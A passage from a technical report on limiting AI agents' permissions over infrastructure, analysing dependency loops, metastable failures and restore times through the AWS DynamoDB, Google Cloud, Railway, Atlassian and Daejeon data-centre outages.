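Together, these require the limit for login to be at least 1.5 hours shorter than itself, which is impossible. In practice, neither system could restart if both were down. The shop would need another way to get access, such as an emergency account that doesn't use the login service.

Such loops are easy to create in a large organisation. Mogul, Isaacs and Welch (2017) note in *Thinking about Availability in Large Service Infrastructures* that one cloud service can rely on dozens of systems, some of which depend on each other. According to Klein and Klein, Google prohibits loops within a group of low-dependency services so that engineers have a clear order for restarting everything else.

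Railway's support site runs on Railway itself, so an outage can also stop customers from asking for help. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) mentions this setup in its account of an attack on the company in October. Railway's *Dashboard and API unavailable, builds paused* (2026) shows that the support site had problems for about 11 hours on 21 October, and that customers couldn't submit new requests there for part of that time. PocketOS had needed Railway's staff to recover its data in April, and a customer in the same position on 21 October would have had to find another way to contact them.

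Shared providers are also a problem because the formula considers one failed dependency at a time. At the worst point of the outage, a Railway customer with a main site on Metal and a standby on AWS would have lost both, because both needed routes from Google Cloud. The customer might not have expected them to fail together.

Something similar happened in May 2024 to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund that kept copies of its systems in two Google Cloud regions. The Stack reports that Google's staff had left a setting blank, which caused UniSuper's private cloud to be deleted automatically after a fixed term. Google deleted both copies. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024), the fund would have lost all the data it stored with Google if a third party had not held a backup.

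### Reliability targets for dependencies

Organisations can guard against some of these failures by setting stricter requirements for a dependency than for the system that uses it. AWS calculates a system's maximum availability by multiplying the availabilities of all its hard dependencies. If a service needs five systems that each work 99.99% of the time, it can work at most 99.95% of the time, which means about 4.4 hours of downtime a year even if the service never fails on its own.

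Treynor and colleagues describe Google's rule of thumb, the "rule of the extra 9", that a critical dependency should have a tenth of the downtime of the service that relies on it. In their example, a service with a 99.99% availability target may be down for 53 minutes a year. Five independent dependencies at 99.999% use up about 26 of those minutes, leaving 27 for the service's own faults. The service is expected to have one full outage a year and three that each affect a fifth of it, equivalent to 1.6 full outages, so staff have about 17 minutes to notice and fix each one.

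A dependency shared by several parts of a service counts once in this calculation, however deep in the chain it is, because its failure stops the whole service anyway. Google also gives each service an error budget, which is the total downtime its target permits over a month or a quarter, and freezes ordinary changes once the service has used it up. Condition (1) doesn't limit total downtime, and an organisation could use an error budget as that limit.

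But an availability target doesn't limit how long a single outage can last. A provider that promises 99.9% availability may be down for 8.76 hours a year, so it could have one outage as long as Railway's every year and still keep its promise. Each of those outages would exceed the 4-hour limit for the shop's checkout. The shop should therefore ask a provider how long its outages last as well as asking about its availability.

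### Finding dependencies in live traffic

Klein and Klein found unrecorded links by watching how Google's services call each other. Each request carries a label that identifies where it began, and the services pass the label along. Engineers collect the requests that began with a member of the public and list every service those requests reached. If the list includes a system that its owners intended only for internal use, the engineers have found a risky dependency. They can redirect the caller to a more suitable system, make the link optional or remove it. Google fixed most of the 30 or so cases in Maps by redirecting the caller or making the link optional.

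This gives a planner better evidence than interviews because it records what the systems do, but it still misses some links. At Google, the label most often gets lost when a service hands work to a separate pool of processes or puts it in a queue. If Railway's proxies updated their routes in the background, the update requests would have started with the proxies, and a search limited to visitors' requests would have missed them. Engineers also can't observe a link that exists only during recovery until a recovery happens.

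Treynor and colleagues warn that a service's list of dependencies may grow over time, so a dependency map made in January could be wrong by June. An organisation that lets an agent add connections between systems should update the inherited limits whenever it adds one.

### Disconnecting systems on purpose

A more direct way to find a dependency is to cut it off and see what stops. Treynor and colleagues recommend fault injection, in which engineers make a dependency fail during a test, and larger disaster exercises to reveal unexpected links. Railway could have tested this by disconnecting everything on Google Cloud for longer than the routes lasted, then restarting it all from a complete stop. The restart might have revealed the limit at GitHub, and it would have let Railway measure its recovery time.

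Such a test can cause the outage it is meant to prevent. Railway could have run it on a separate copy of its platform, but a copy with little traffic might not have sent GitHub enough requests to reach the limit. An organisation can reduce the risk by disconnecting one small group of customers first and agreeing in advance when to stop.

After the outage, Railway announced that it would spread its control database across Google Cloud, AWS and Metal, and keep Google's services only as a standby for the systems that carry customers' traffic. The October attack didn't test this change, because Railway didn't lose a provider. Its dashboard, API and builds were down for hours, but it did not list running workloads among the affected components. Deliberately disconnecting from Google would give better evidence of whether the change works.

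Organisations can also limit the damage from dependencies they haven't found by making changes in stages. In February 2026, Railway's own automated system for stopping abuse shut down legitimate workloads, including databases. Railway was introducing the system's new rules gradually, and the mistake affected less than 3% of its servers and workloads (Over, 2026, *Incident Report*). An agent could likewise change a few servers, wait until the caches have expired, and continue only if everything still works. Staging doesn't help with an action that takes effect everywhere at once, such as suspending an account.

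### Simulating an agent's action first

Some changes are too dangerous to try even on a few servers. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) proposes simulating them. The system it describes helps security teams respond to an intruder moving between computers on a network. A trained policy decides how to investigate, and a language model explains the recommendation to a human analyst. Responses include isolating a computer or disabling an account, which can stop an attack but also halt business operations.

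Before a response takes effect, a "Response Sandbox" tests it on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the current network, and checks for cascading failures. The test might show that isolating one machine would cut off the only server that translates website names into addresses. The result goes into the incident record. Irreversible actions always need a person's approval. Vallabhaneni and colleagues are inconsistent about reversible actions. In one passage they let the system carry them out automatically, but elsewhere they require approval for any change to infrastructure.

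The tests measured how quickly the system loads data and responds to alerts, and how accurately it detects attacks, but not whether the sandbox predicts cascades correctly. The median time from the first warning to a recommendation was 6.3 seconds, but the timed stages didn't include the sandbox, so its effect on response speed is also unknown. The earlier results for GuardedAct, which simulates repairs to online services, are better evidence that simulation can prevent harm, although they don't show how well this sandbox would work.

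A simulation can reveal only the links on its map. SENTINEL-RL builds its map from records of logins and connections between computers, which might not include a shared cloud account or a limit set by an outside company such as GitHub. The simulation would also have to model the passage of time. If Railway had simulated the loss of Google Cloud and checked the result after five minutes, it would have found the workloads on AWS and Metal still serving visitors.

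For a permission rule, the simulation would need to estimate how long each affected system would be down, so that the organisation could compare that time with the system's inherited limit. Disconnection tests could supply the cache lifetimes and restart times. They would also help check the map, because a system that stops in the test but keeps running in the simulation has an unrecorded dependency.

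## Amazon Web Services, October 2025: how an outage outlasts its cause

Railway needed hours to restart its platform after Google lifted the suspension. An outage at AWS seven months earlier was harder to end, because the recovery itself overloaded the systems that were recovering. Late on 19 October 2025, two automated programs interfered with each other and erased the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but customers in the Northern Virginia region had trouble starting new servers until the following afternoon. Signal stopped working, and Slack and Zoom had problems, according to Gergely, in *What caused the large AWS outage?*

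Both programs followed fixed rules and were not AI agents. The outage still matters for the permission rule because condition (1) assumes that an organisation can measure each system's restore time separately.

### How two programs erased an address

Programs connect to DynamoDB by name, and the Domain Name System (DNS) translates that name into the numerical addresses of load balancers, which spread incoming requests across many servers. AWS changes its DNS records so often that it has automated the work. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a program called the DNS Planner, which regularly writes a plan listing the load balancers and how much traffic each should get. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans independently, so the work continues if one copy fails.

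The fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when events happen in a particular order:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use and began updating DynamoDB's addresses one by one, but ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied the latest one to every address.
3. The fast Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
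4. At the same time, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, so the check was out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and left the address record empty.

The next plan should have repaired the record within moments, but it failed, as did every later update. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained in a talk transcribed by Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, that each update also saves a pointer to the plan it replaces, so that engineers can go back to that plan. The current plan no longer existed, so the software couldn't save the pointer. Engineers had to repair the record by hand, and several of their recovery tools didn't work because they relied on the Enactor.

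The feature for undoing a bad plan therefore helped keep DynamoDB down. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) lists it among five reliability features that contributed to the outage, along with the duplicate Enactors and the clean-up. Tests of an agent's undo feature should include a damaged system as well as a healthy one.

### How the outage spread

| Pacific time | Event |
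|---|---|
| 23:48, 19 October | The address record becomes empty, and new connections to DynamoDB fail |
| 00:38, 20 October | Engineers trace the failure to DynamoDB's DNS records |
| 02:25 | Engineers restore the records |
| 02:40 | The last cached empty answers expire, and all customers can connect again |
| 04:14 | Engineers limit new work for the overloaded server manager and begin restarting its machines |
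| 05:28 | The server manager recovers, and a backlog of network updates begins to move |
| 09:36 | Engineers stop load balancers from removing capacity automatically |
| 10:36 | New servers get their network settings at normal speed |
| 13:50 | Customers can start servers normally |
| 14:20 | The last container services recover, and AWS considers the event over |

EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, kept its existing servers running throughout. To start a new server, EC2's server manager needs a current lease on a physical machine. The lease is a temporary claim that the manager renews by checking the machine every few minutes. These checks depend on the DynamoDB database, so they failed while it was unreachable, and the leases gradually expired over more than two and a half hours.

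When DynamoDB returned, the server manager tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before finishing, and each failure added work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers tried several measures before they limited the incoming work and restarted the manager's machines, which emptied the queues.

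By then, network updates had piled up too. New servers could start, but many had no working network connection for some time. Load balancers tested these servers before their network settings arrived, removed them when they failed, and put them back when they passed the next test. This switching overloaded the testing system, which then took healthy capacity out of service.

Another automatic repair caused an even longer outage. Redshift, a service for analysing data, replaces machines whose credentials expire. It began doing this while EC2 couldn't supply new machines, which left some customers' databases unusable. AWS finished restoring them at 04:05 on 21 October, more than 25 hours after it repaired DynamoDB's addresses.

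### Overload that continues without its cause

Bronson and colleagues named this pattern metastable failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). A temporary problem, the trigger, overloads a system, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. Brooker (2021) thinks the idea is less new than they suggest, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

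AWS doesn't use the term, but the server manager's behaviour fits it. DynamoDB was working again from 02:25, but the manager stayed busy without making progress until engineers stepped in at 04:14. The network backlog may just have been a long queue that would eventually have cleared.

Retries are the most common cause of such a loop. Suppose the fictional online shop's login service can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally gets 600. If a customer's app gets no answer within two seconds, it resends the request, up to two times. The service queues up to 5,000 requests and drops any beyond that.

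An agent changes a setting that slows the service to 300 requests a second. The queue fills, and a minute later the agent reverses the change. The service can again answer 1,000 requests a second, but a new request now has 5,000 ahead of it and waits five seconds. By the time the service answers, the app has given up. Every login fails, so each one produces three requests:

600 × 3 = 1,800 requests a second, against a capacity of 1,000

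Nobody can log in even after the agent has completely undone its change, because the queue stays full and the service uses all its capacity on answers that arrive too late.

To end the outage, the shop has to reduce the load far below its normal level. If it admits only 300 logins a second, retries can raise the load to no more than 900, and the queue starts to shrink. After about half a minute the wait falls below two seconds, logins succeed, and the retries stop. The shop can then let the other customers back in gradually. It could also restart the service to empty the queue, as AWS did with its server manager.

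Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, derive a load below which a system always recovers once the trigger has gone. If the feedback loop adds work without reducing capacity, as here, then:

safe load = normal capacity ÷ the most that retries can multiply the work

For the login service this is 1,000 ÷ 3, or about 333 requests a second. At its normal load of 600, the service is vulnerable, and whether it recovers by itself depends on how severe the trigger is and how long it lasts. If the agent had reversed its change within three seconds, the queue would still have been short and the service would have recovered. Fast automatic undo can therefore prevent this kind of outage, but undoing the change a minute later would not end it.

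Most organisations run their systems above the safe load because spare capacity is expensive. Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and added a case from Twitter, which gave them 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, both large cloud providers and smaller companies. They attribute at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade to metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours. About 45% of the triggers were either hidden bugs or engineers' errors such as faulty settings.

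These figures show that an ordinary configuration mistake, which an agent could easily make, can be enough to start a metastable outage. They don't show what share of all outages are metastable, because companies mostly publish reports on severe incidents and the researchers often had to infer the cause from incomplete descriptions.

### What this does to the time to restore

Suppose AWS had let an agent manage DynamoDB's DNS records, and the tolerable downtime was 4 hours. A planner who measured only DynamoDB's recovery would have recorded 2 hours and 52 minutes, including the time to notice the problem, and let the agent work unsupervised because that left a margin of over an hour. But if customers could also go only 4 hours without starting new servers, the same error would have exceeded that limit by 10 hours.

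The formula for limits inherited through dependencies would account for this if the planner knew how long EC2's server manager took to restart, but that time depends on how long DynamoDB is down. If DynamoDB had returned after five minutes, few leases would have expired, and the manager might have renewed them without trouble. After two and a half hours, the manager couldn't recover without help. A drill that disconnected DynamoDB for five minutes would have produced a restart time too short to use in planning for a longer outage.

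A measured recovery time is therefore valid only for outages about as long as the one in the drill, and for a similar load. AWS is adding tests of the server manager's recovery to its existing large-scale tests. An organisation that can't run such a test could use a model instead. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulation and emulated services to predict when a service is vulnerable. However, *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) treats predicting how long a service would take to recover as a research question.

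Even without a feedback loop, a longer outage takes longer to clear up. If every request that arrived during an outage still needs processing, then:

time to clear the backlog = length of outage × normal load ÷ (capacity − normal load)

A system that can process 1,000 orders a second and normally gets 600 needs 4.5 hours to catch up after a three-hour outage. If it normally gets 900, it needs 27 hours. This catch-up time belongs in condition (1) as part of the time to redo work. A planner who uses a fixed estimate will understate it for busy systems, which are often the ones that can tolerate the least downtime.

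### Google Cloud's outages in 2025 and 2026

Google Cloud had a shorter outage on 12 June 2025, but it reached every region almost at once. According to Google's incident report, reprinted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the fault was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. Google had added new code to it region by region on 29 May. The rollout caused no trouble because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy record arrived.

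Two weeks later, a policy record with blank fields was inserted into the database. Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty code within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In the large us-central1 region, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they needed. Google had to slow the restarts, and recovery there took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Some products had problems for about seven hours, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*.

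Google had introduced the code in stages, but no stage could reveal the fault. *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (Hochstein, 2025) compares such code to a land mine that nobody steps on during the rollout. An agent's staged change can fail the same way if only a monthly report or an unusual customer triggers the fault. The tester has to trigger the new behaviour at each stage instead of just waiting for complaints.

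Google now plans to copy such records gradually, with time to check them, even where the business wants them everywhere immediately. Regions will then hold different data during the copying, and Hochstein asks whether this might cause a future incident. A customer who has just raised a quota might also find that the new limit works in one region but not another.

Two outages in 2026 also began with physical faults that affected much more than the equipment involved. On 20 August, planned fibre maintenance reduced network capacity between data centres in Oregon, and automatic rerouting failed. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the congestion caused delays and more retries. Engineers moved traffic away, restored the network and brought the traffic back in stages. Most services recovered along with the network, so this was not clearly a metastable failure, but some queued work took longer to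 clear.

In October, a power failure stopped one of the three zones in Google's UK region. Google Cloud (2026) says work moving out of that zone then overloaded the other two. After the power returned, most of the delay came from checking storage devices that had shut down abruptly. Engineers chose not to restart services early because that could have made the damage worse.

| Outage | Time until the cause was gone | Length of the outage |
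|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | 2 h 37 min | 14 h 32 min; some databases over 28 h |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | 40 min | Up to about 2 h 40 min for Service Control; about 7 h for some products |
| Google Cloud, August 2026 | At most 2 h 22 min | 2 h 22 min; some backlogs took longer |
| Google Cloud, October 2026 | 1 h 20 min | 6 h 8 min for most customers |

### How many systems an agent may change, and how fast

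A recovery tier reflects how much an outage of one system matters and doesn't account for how many systems one mistake can break. Suppose the shop puts its logging software in the bottom tier because staff can manage without logs for a week. The software runs on every server, so an agent that installs a faulty version everywhere could take down all the shop's systems. A permission rule therefore needs to limit how many systems an agent changes at once and how quickly it moves to the next group.

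Spare capacity gives a limit on the number. Huang and colleagues prove that a metastable failure can't begin unless the trigger is large enough to overload the system. If the changed servers might all fail, then:

servers changed at once < (capacity − peak load) ÷ capacity per server

The login service has 200 servers, each able to answer 5 requests a second. At its evening peak it gets 850 requests a second, so the limit is (1,000 − 850) ÷ 5 = 30 servers. An agent that changes 20 servers at a time could break all 20 without overloading the other 180.

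The agent should wait at least as long as the shop takes to notice a fault before it changes the next group of servers. If that takes 30 minutes and the agent changes ten servers a minute, it will have changed all 200 before anyone notices the first failure. If it changes 20 at a time and waits 30 minutes between groups, the whole service takes about four and a half hours, but a fault that shows up promptly will affect only the first 20. For an urgent security fix, the shop may accept more risk and have a person approve a faster schedule.

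These limits have to be based on how many systems a change affects, not how many commands the agent runs. One DNS update disconnected a whole region at AWS, and one record was copied to every region at Google. An agent limited to one change an hour could have caused either outage with its first change. The only ways to roll out such a change in stages are to divide the system or slow down the copying. AWS is dividing DynamoDB into isolated cells, each with its own DNS management, so that a single update can't affect the whole region.

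The limits also have to apply to automatic repairs and restarts. AWS is adding what it calls "velocity control" to its load balancers, which limits how much capacity each can remove after failed tests. It is also changing the system that distributes network settings so that it accepts less new work when its queue is long. The shop could limit its agent in the same way by having its deployment software reject further changes while a queue is growing or a service is recovering.

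A way to stop everything is also useful. AWS paused its DNS automation worldwide in case the same race condition occurred elsewhere. Howard said this was acceptable because DynamoDB doesn't need extra capacity at short notice. But the pause didn't take effect everywhere until 12:38 UTC, nearly six hours after the outage began. An organisation should measure how long it takes to stop all its agents, since any still running could repeat the error.

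### How far the cases apply to AI agents

Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem* (2025) raises the question of what will happen when AI agents amplify a fault. The AWS outage most closely resembles one started by an agent in what happened after the trigger. EC2's leases would have expired in the same way if an agent, or an engineer typing a command, had emptied the DNS record. An agent with broad permissions, such as Kiro in the Cost Explorer outage, can start a cascade without taking part in the rest of it.

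An agent can also cause a race condition by acting on an outdated check. A coding agent may read a system's settings, work for ten minutes and then write its changes, while a person or another agent changes the same settings. To prevent this, the system can check the settings again at the moment of writing and reject the agent's change if they are different. Many databases can do this automatically, and it works regardless of how the agent reached its decision.

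The comparison is weaker on scale, because few organisations have a system as central as DynamoDB, and fewer still would let an agent control its addresses. An agent that maintains one small website with plenty of spare capacity is unlikely to cause anything similar. The shop can check this by comparing each service's peak load with its safe load, then concentrate its limits on the vulnerable ones.

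Agents are also harder to test exhaustively. After the outage, AWS built a formal model of the DNS system, a mathematical description that software can use to check every possible sequence of events. AWS found that the original design was sound and that later changes had introduced the fault. It used the model to check its repair, and had the automation running again in every region by 28 October. Nobody can list everything a language model might do with a set of commands, but an organisation can build a formal model of the fixed software around the agent and check that no sequence of permitted commands breaks the limits on number and speed.

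An agent might do better than the Enactor by recognising that a plan was strangely old and stopping to ask. But it might also retry a failed command again and again. Payette (2025), in *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage*, advises ordinary users not to keep checking apps that have failed, because the extra demand slows the recovery. Agents likewise need a fixed retry limit and longer, randomly varied waits between attempts, so that hundreds of them don't all return the moment a service comes back.

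## Atlassian and South Korea's government: restoring took far longer than planned

The AWS outage showed that a restore time measured in a short drill may not hold in a long outage. It also may not hold for a different kind of damage. In April 2022 Atlassian, which sells the work-tracking program Jira and the document-sharing program Confluence, accidentally deleted hundreds of customers' sites. Atlassian regularly tested its backups, but restoring the sites took up to two weeks. In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre stopped 709 systems, and restoring them all took 95 days. AI agents were not involved in either incident, but condition (1) of the permission rule needs a realistic restore time whatever caused the damage.

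### How Atlassian deleted 883 sites

On 5 April 2022, Atlassian's engineers ran a script to remove an old add-on from customers' sites. A site contains all the Atlassian products that a customer uses there. According to Atlassian's post-incident review (2022), the team requesting the removal had supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of those of the add-on. The deletion command accepted both kinds of identifier without warning, and the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes.

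Several precautions had failed to catch the mistake. Reviewers checked which command the script called but not the identifiers. A test in staging couldn't reveal the problem because the identifiers didn't exist there. The engineers then ran the script on 30 real sites without trouble, but those sites' identifiers were correct because they dated from before the mix-up. A trial on a few systems is therefore a poor test of a list unless it uses entries from that list. An agent working through such a list should check that each entry is the type of item it means to delete.

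Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the script deleted the sites through a standard procedure. A customer reported a problem eight minutes after the deletions began, while the script was still running. Atlassian started its incident process 31 minutes after that report. If the script worked at a steady pace, about two-thirds of the sites still existed at the time of the report. An automatic limit on deletions per minute could have saved most of them.

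### Two ways to restore a site

Atlassian met its recovery point objective (RPO) of one hour but missed its recovery time objective (RTO). The review doesn't state the RTO in hours, but Atlassian's current resilience page gives six hours. If the RTO was the same in 2022, the first customers to get their sites back waited more than ten times as long as the objective, and the last waited up to 56 times as long.

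The engineers used two methods:

| | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Create a new site and move the old data into it | Recreate the deleted records under their old identifiers |
| Steps | About 70, mostly one after another | Over 30, many at the same time |
| Time | About 48 hours per batch of sites | About 12 hours per site |
| Period of use | 5–14 April | 14–17 April |
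| Sites restored | 112 | 771 |
| Share of affected users | 53% | 47% |

Atlassian first used the method it had used before to restore small numbers of sites. Each new site got new identifiers, and engineers had to replace the old ones wherever they appeared, including in add-ons made by other companies. They worked out that restoring everyone this way would take three weeks. On 9 April they proposed keeping the old identifiers, which removed more than half of the steps, but they needed several more days to adapt their scripts and test the new process.

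Atlassian spent most of the outage restoring 13% of the sites, then used a faster method to restore the other 87% in about four days. A full-scale rehearsal might have led it to that method before the incident. It would still have missed a six-hour recovery objective, because the faster method took 12 hours for a single site.

Atlassian restored most sites to a point five minutes before the deletion. It discovered only in a later audit that, for 57 customers, engineers had retrieved some backups by hand and restored certain databases to an earlier point. Atlassian said it had since recovered the missing data and was helping those customers apply it. On these figures, the company would have met condition (2) but failed condition (1) for any customer who couldn't wait several days.

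### Why restoring some customers was harder than restoring all

Atlassian had rehearsed many kinds of failure. If it lost a group of data centres, a standby copy took over automatically, typically within 60 to 120 seconds. It tested restoring individual data stores from backups, and it regularly recovered data for one or a few customers at a time who had deleted it by accident. It also says it could have restored all its customers to a new environment. But it had no automated way to restore hundreds of customers into an environment that other customers were still using.

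Atlassian's restore was difficult because each data store held records from many customers. Engineers could have replaced whole stores with backups if every customer had lost their data. But in April 2022 more than 99.6% of customers were still working, and a full restore would have erased what they had entered since the backup. The engineers had to extract the deleted customers' records from the backups and merge them into the live data.

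Restore time therefore doesn't rise steadily with the amount of damage. Atlassian could recover from losing a group of data centres in two minutes but needed up to two weeks to restore data for 0.4% of its customers. An agent that tidies up accounts in a shared database could easily cause damage that is slow to repair in the same way. A planner who had timed only a full database restore would be using the wrong measurement for that repair.

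### The fire in Daejeon

South Korea's National Information Resources Service runs computer systems for ministries and other public bodies. On the evening of 26 September 2025, contractors at its centre in Daejeon were moving lithium-ion batteries out of a server room when one caught fire. The fire burned out the room, and the centre shut down all its systems overnight, according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a report by the country's National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회).

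Only 96 of the 709 systems were in the burnt room. The others couldn't run until staff repaired the air conditioning and network, which took about two days. Soot and dust had also reached equipment in neighbouring rooms, and cleaning the storage in one of them took until 17 October. The cabinet approved the main budget for replacement equipment on 21 October, 25 days after the fire.

The interior ministry first suggested recovery would take at least two weeks but soon lengthened its estimate, according to Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*. The centre restored 693 systems on site by 14 November. The remaining 16 moved to a centre in Daegu and were running by 30 December.

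### Recovery by grade

The government had graded its systems by importance, with grade 1 for those it considered essential. The table combines figures from Asia News Network, Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*, Asia Business Daily's *309 National Information Resources Service Systems Restored After Fire* and the National AI Strategy Committee. Officials first counted 647 affected systems and later 709.

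| Date | All systems restored | Grade 1 | Grade 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 73 of 647 (11%) | 55.6% | – |
| 2 October | 110 of 647 (17%) | – | – |
| 15 October | 309 of 709 (43.6%) | 77.5% | 54.4% |
| 14 November | 693 of 709 (97.7%) | – | – |
| 30 December | 709 of 709 | 100% | 100% |

Higher-graded systems generally came back sooner, but more than a fifth of the essential systems were still down after more than 18 days. South Korea's state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, examined 58 systems that needed the highest recovery priority. Twelve took more than three weeks to restore, and ten of those took more than four, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026).

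The auditor found that the service's 2025 manual set no recovery times for the different grades of system, so there was no official target to compare these times with. It also found that after the fire, staff concentrated on the most heavily damaged rooms without considering which systems mattered most, so the grades didn't determine the order of repair.

Some of the grades were also wrong. *공공 정보시스템 1.5만개 등급 확정…DR 큰 장 선다* (최, 2026) reports that systems with few users had received low grades even when an outage would seriously affect people's lives, and that staff restored them late. In August 2026 the interior ministry finished regrading 15,033 public systems by their effect on the public. The data objectives and means of recovery below come from the National AI Strategy Committee's February 2026 proposal.

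| New grade | Systems | RTO | Proposed RPO | Proposed means of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, core national systems | 73 | 1 hour | Real time | Two sites running at once |
| A2, essential public services | 157 | 3–12 hours | Minutes | A standby system |
| A3, important administration | 671 | 1–5 days | Minutes | Copied data, restored onto other servers |
| A4, everything else | 14,132 | 3 weeks | None given | Backups stored at another site |

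At least some of the auditor's 58 systems would probably be in A1 today. A system that took three weeks to restore took about 500 times as long as the new one-hour objective allows. The slowest system took four and a half times as long as even the A4 objective allows.

The reviewing committee raised the grades of some systems and lowered the grades of others for which agencies had asked too much, so agencies had erred in both directions ISO warns about. A permission rule based on the old grades would have let an AI agent work freely on systems that the government now considers vital.

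Using the new grades to decide how much autonomy an AI agent gets would be risky, because 94% of the systems are in A4. Under the February proposal, 7,373 A4 systems were still waiting for off-site backups, and the committee's schedule for them ran until 2030.

In October 2026, the interior ministry confirmed the one-hour recovery objective for the most important systems, according to 최 (2026), in *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄*. Two sites running at once should help if one burns down, but like other live replicas, they would not protect against an agent's error in the data.

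### A file store with no second copy

The fire permanently destroyed G-Drive, an online store that held 858 terabytes of civil servants' work files. According to Herald Business's *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”* (2026), the auditor found that the service had excluded G-Drive from its backups because the data were large and unstructured (files rather than database records). It had excluded a fire agency data store for the same reason and lost that too.

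A second copy would have saved the ministry's files, but restoring all 858 terabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would still have taken almost eight days. The ministry would not have learned this by timing the restore of a small sample of files.

G-Drive had no clean copy, so it would have failed condition (2) whatever its RPO. A rule based only on downtime might still have let an agent reorganise it, since many officials can work for a few days without their old files.

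Other systems had backups that offered little protection. The auditor found that 237 of the 709 kept their backups in the same server room as the original data, a setup much like PocketOS's.

Staff couldn't always use the recovery systems they had. Of the 709 systems, 54 had a disaster recovery system, but the service used only seven of these after the fire. An early report, Asia Business Daily's *Redundancy Not Implemented in Cloud Environment* (2025), described disaster recovery as established for servers in the burnt zone and incomplete only for the cloud part. But Asia Business Daily's later *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reported that none of the 96 destroyed systems had disaster recovery. In March 2024, an agency had asked the service to set it up for a grade 1 system. The service refused the next month because it hadn't yet decided on a policy for that grade.

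The service underestimated the cost of the fire too. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that the service put the damage at 59.7 billion won, while the auditor put it at 351.1 billion. The figures cover different losses, and about 249 billion won of the auditor's total was indirect, including lost files, officials' lost productivity and the public's lost time. A business impact analysis that counted only buildings and equipment could therefore set the tolerable downtime far too long.

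### Why recovery estimates run short

Drills tend to cover damage that is easy to stage. Atlassian often simulated small, short incidents involving few people, but its April 2022 outage required hundreds of engineers and support staff to work together around the clock. Realistic drills are unpopular because they interrupt the service. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state-owned electricity company, told the National AI Strategy Committee's task force that such drills depend on the determination of the organisation's head. The company cuts the power to its headquarters without warning to test its four-hour objective.

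Some organisations have measured recovery times that are within their objectives. South Korea's National Health Insurance Service told the task force that its standby system takes 1.5 hours on average to start, against an objective of three hours. Many systems at Daejeon had no standby, so staff restored backups by hand and waited for new equipment. One task force member objected that proposed objectives of 12 hours and five days were too lax for systems in a commercial cloud, but hard to meet for an agency that had to buy servers through government procurement.

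Restores also compete for the same people and tools. If engineers can work on only a few systems at a time, then:

time to restore many systems = number of rounds × time per round

Atlassian's second method took 12 hours per site. If engineers worked in back-to-back rounds for four days, they would have restored roughly 100 sites at a time. Suppose the fictional online shop hosts pages for 60 small sellers in one shared database. In every drill, its engineers restored a single seller's page in 2 hours, and they can work on four pages at once. If an agent deleted all 60, they would need 15 rounds, or 30 hours, to restore them.

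The formula can also limit what the agent may do. If sellers can tolerate 12 hours of downtime, and noticing the error and redoing lost work take an hour each, the engineers have 10 hours left, enough for five rounds. So the agent should not be able to delete more than 20 pages before someone notices.

Checking the restored data also takes time. Once Atlassian's engineers had sped up the restores, checking became a bottleneck, and the company brought in more than 450 support engineers to test sites in shifts. Customers then had to confirm that their sites worked. A drill that ends when the database starts leaves out both stages, and it wouldn't reveal an error like the one affecting the 57 customers.

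An error can also damage the means of recovery. Atlassian's script deleted the contact details of the customers whose sites it removed. Most of them couldn't submit a support request either, because the form required a valid site address. The company spent days rebuilding its contact list. In Daejeon, the service ran the equipment while ministries ran the programs on it, and an official from one of the agencies said this left responsibilities unclear. A team running a drill on only its own system would find neither problem.

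### How little a few drills prove

Suppose the shop carries out 20 restore drills on a system and finishes every one within the limit. If the true chance of exceeding the limit is *p*, the probability of 20 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the drills therefore rule out only chances above 14%. For *n* successful drills:

highest chance not ruled out = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

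| Drills, all within the limit | Highest chance of exceeding it that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

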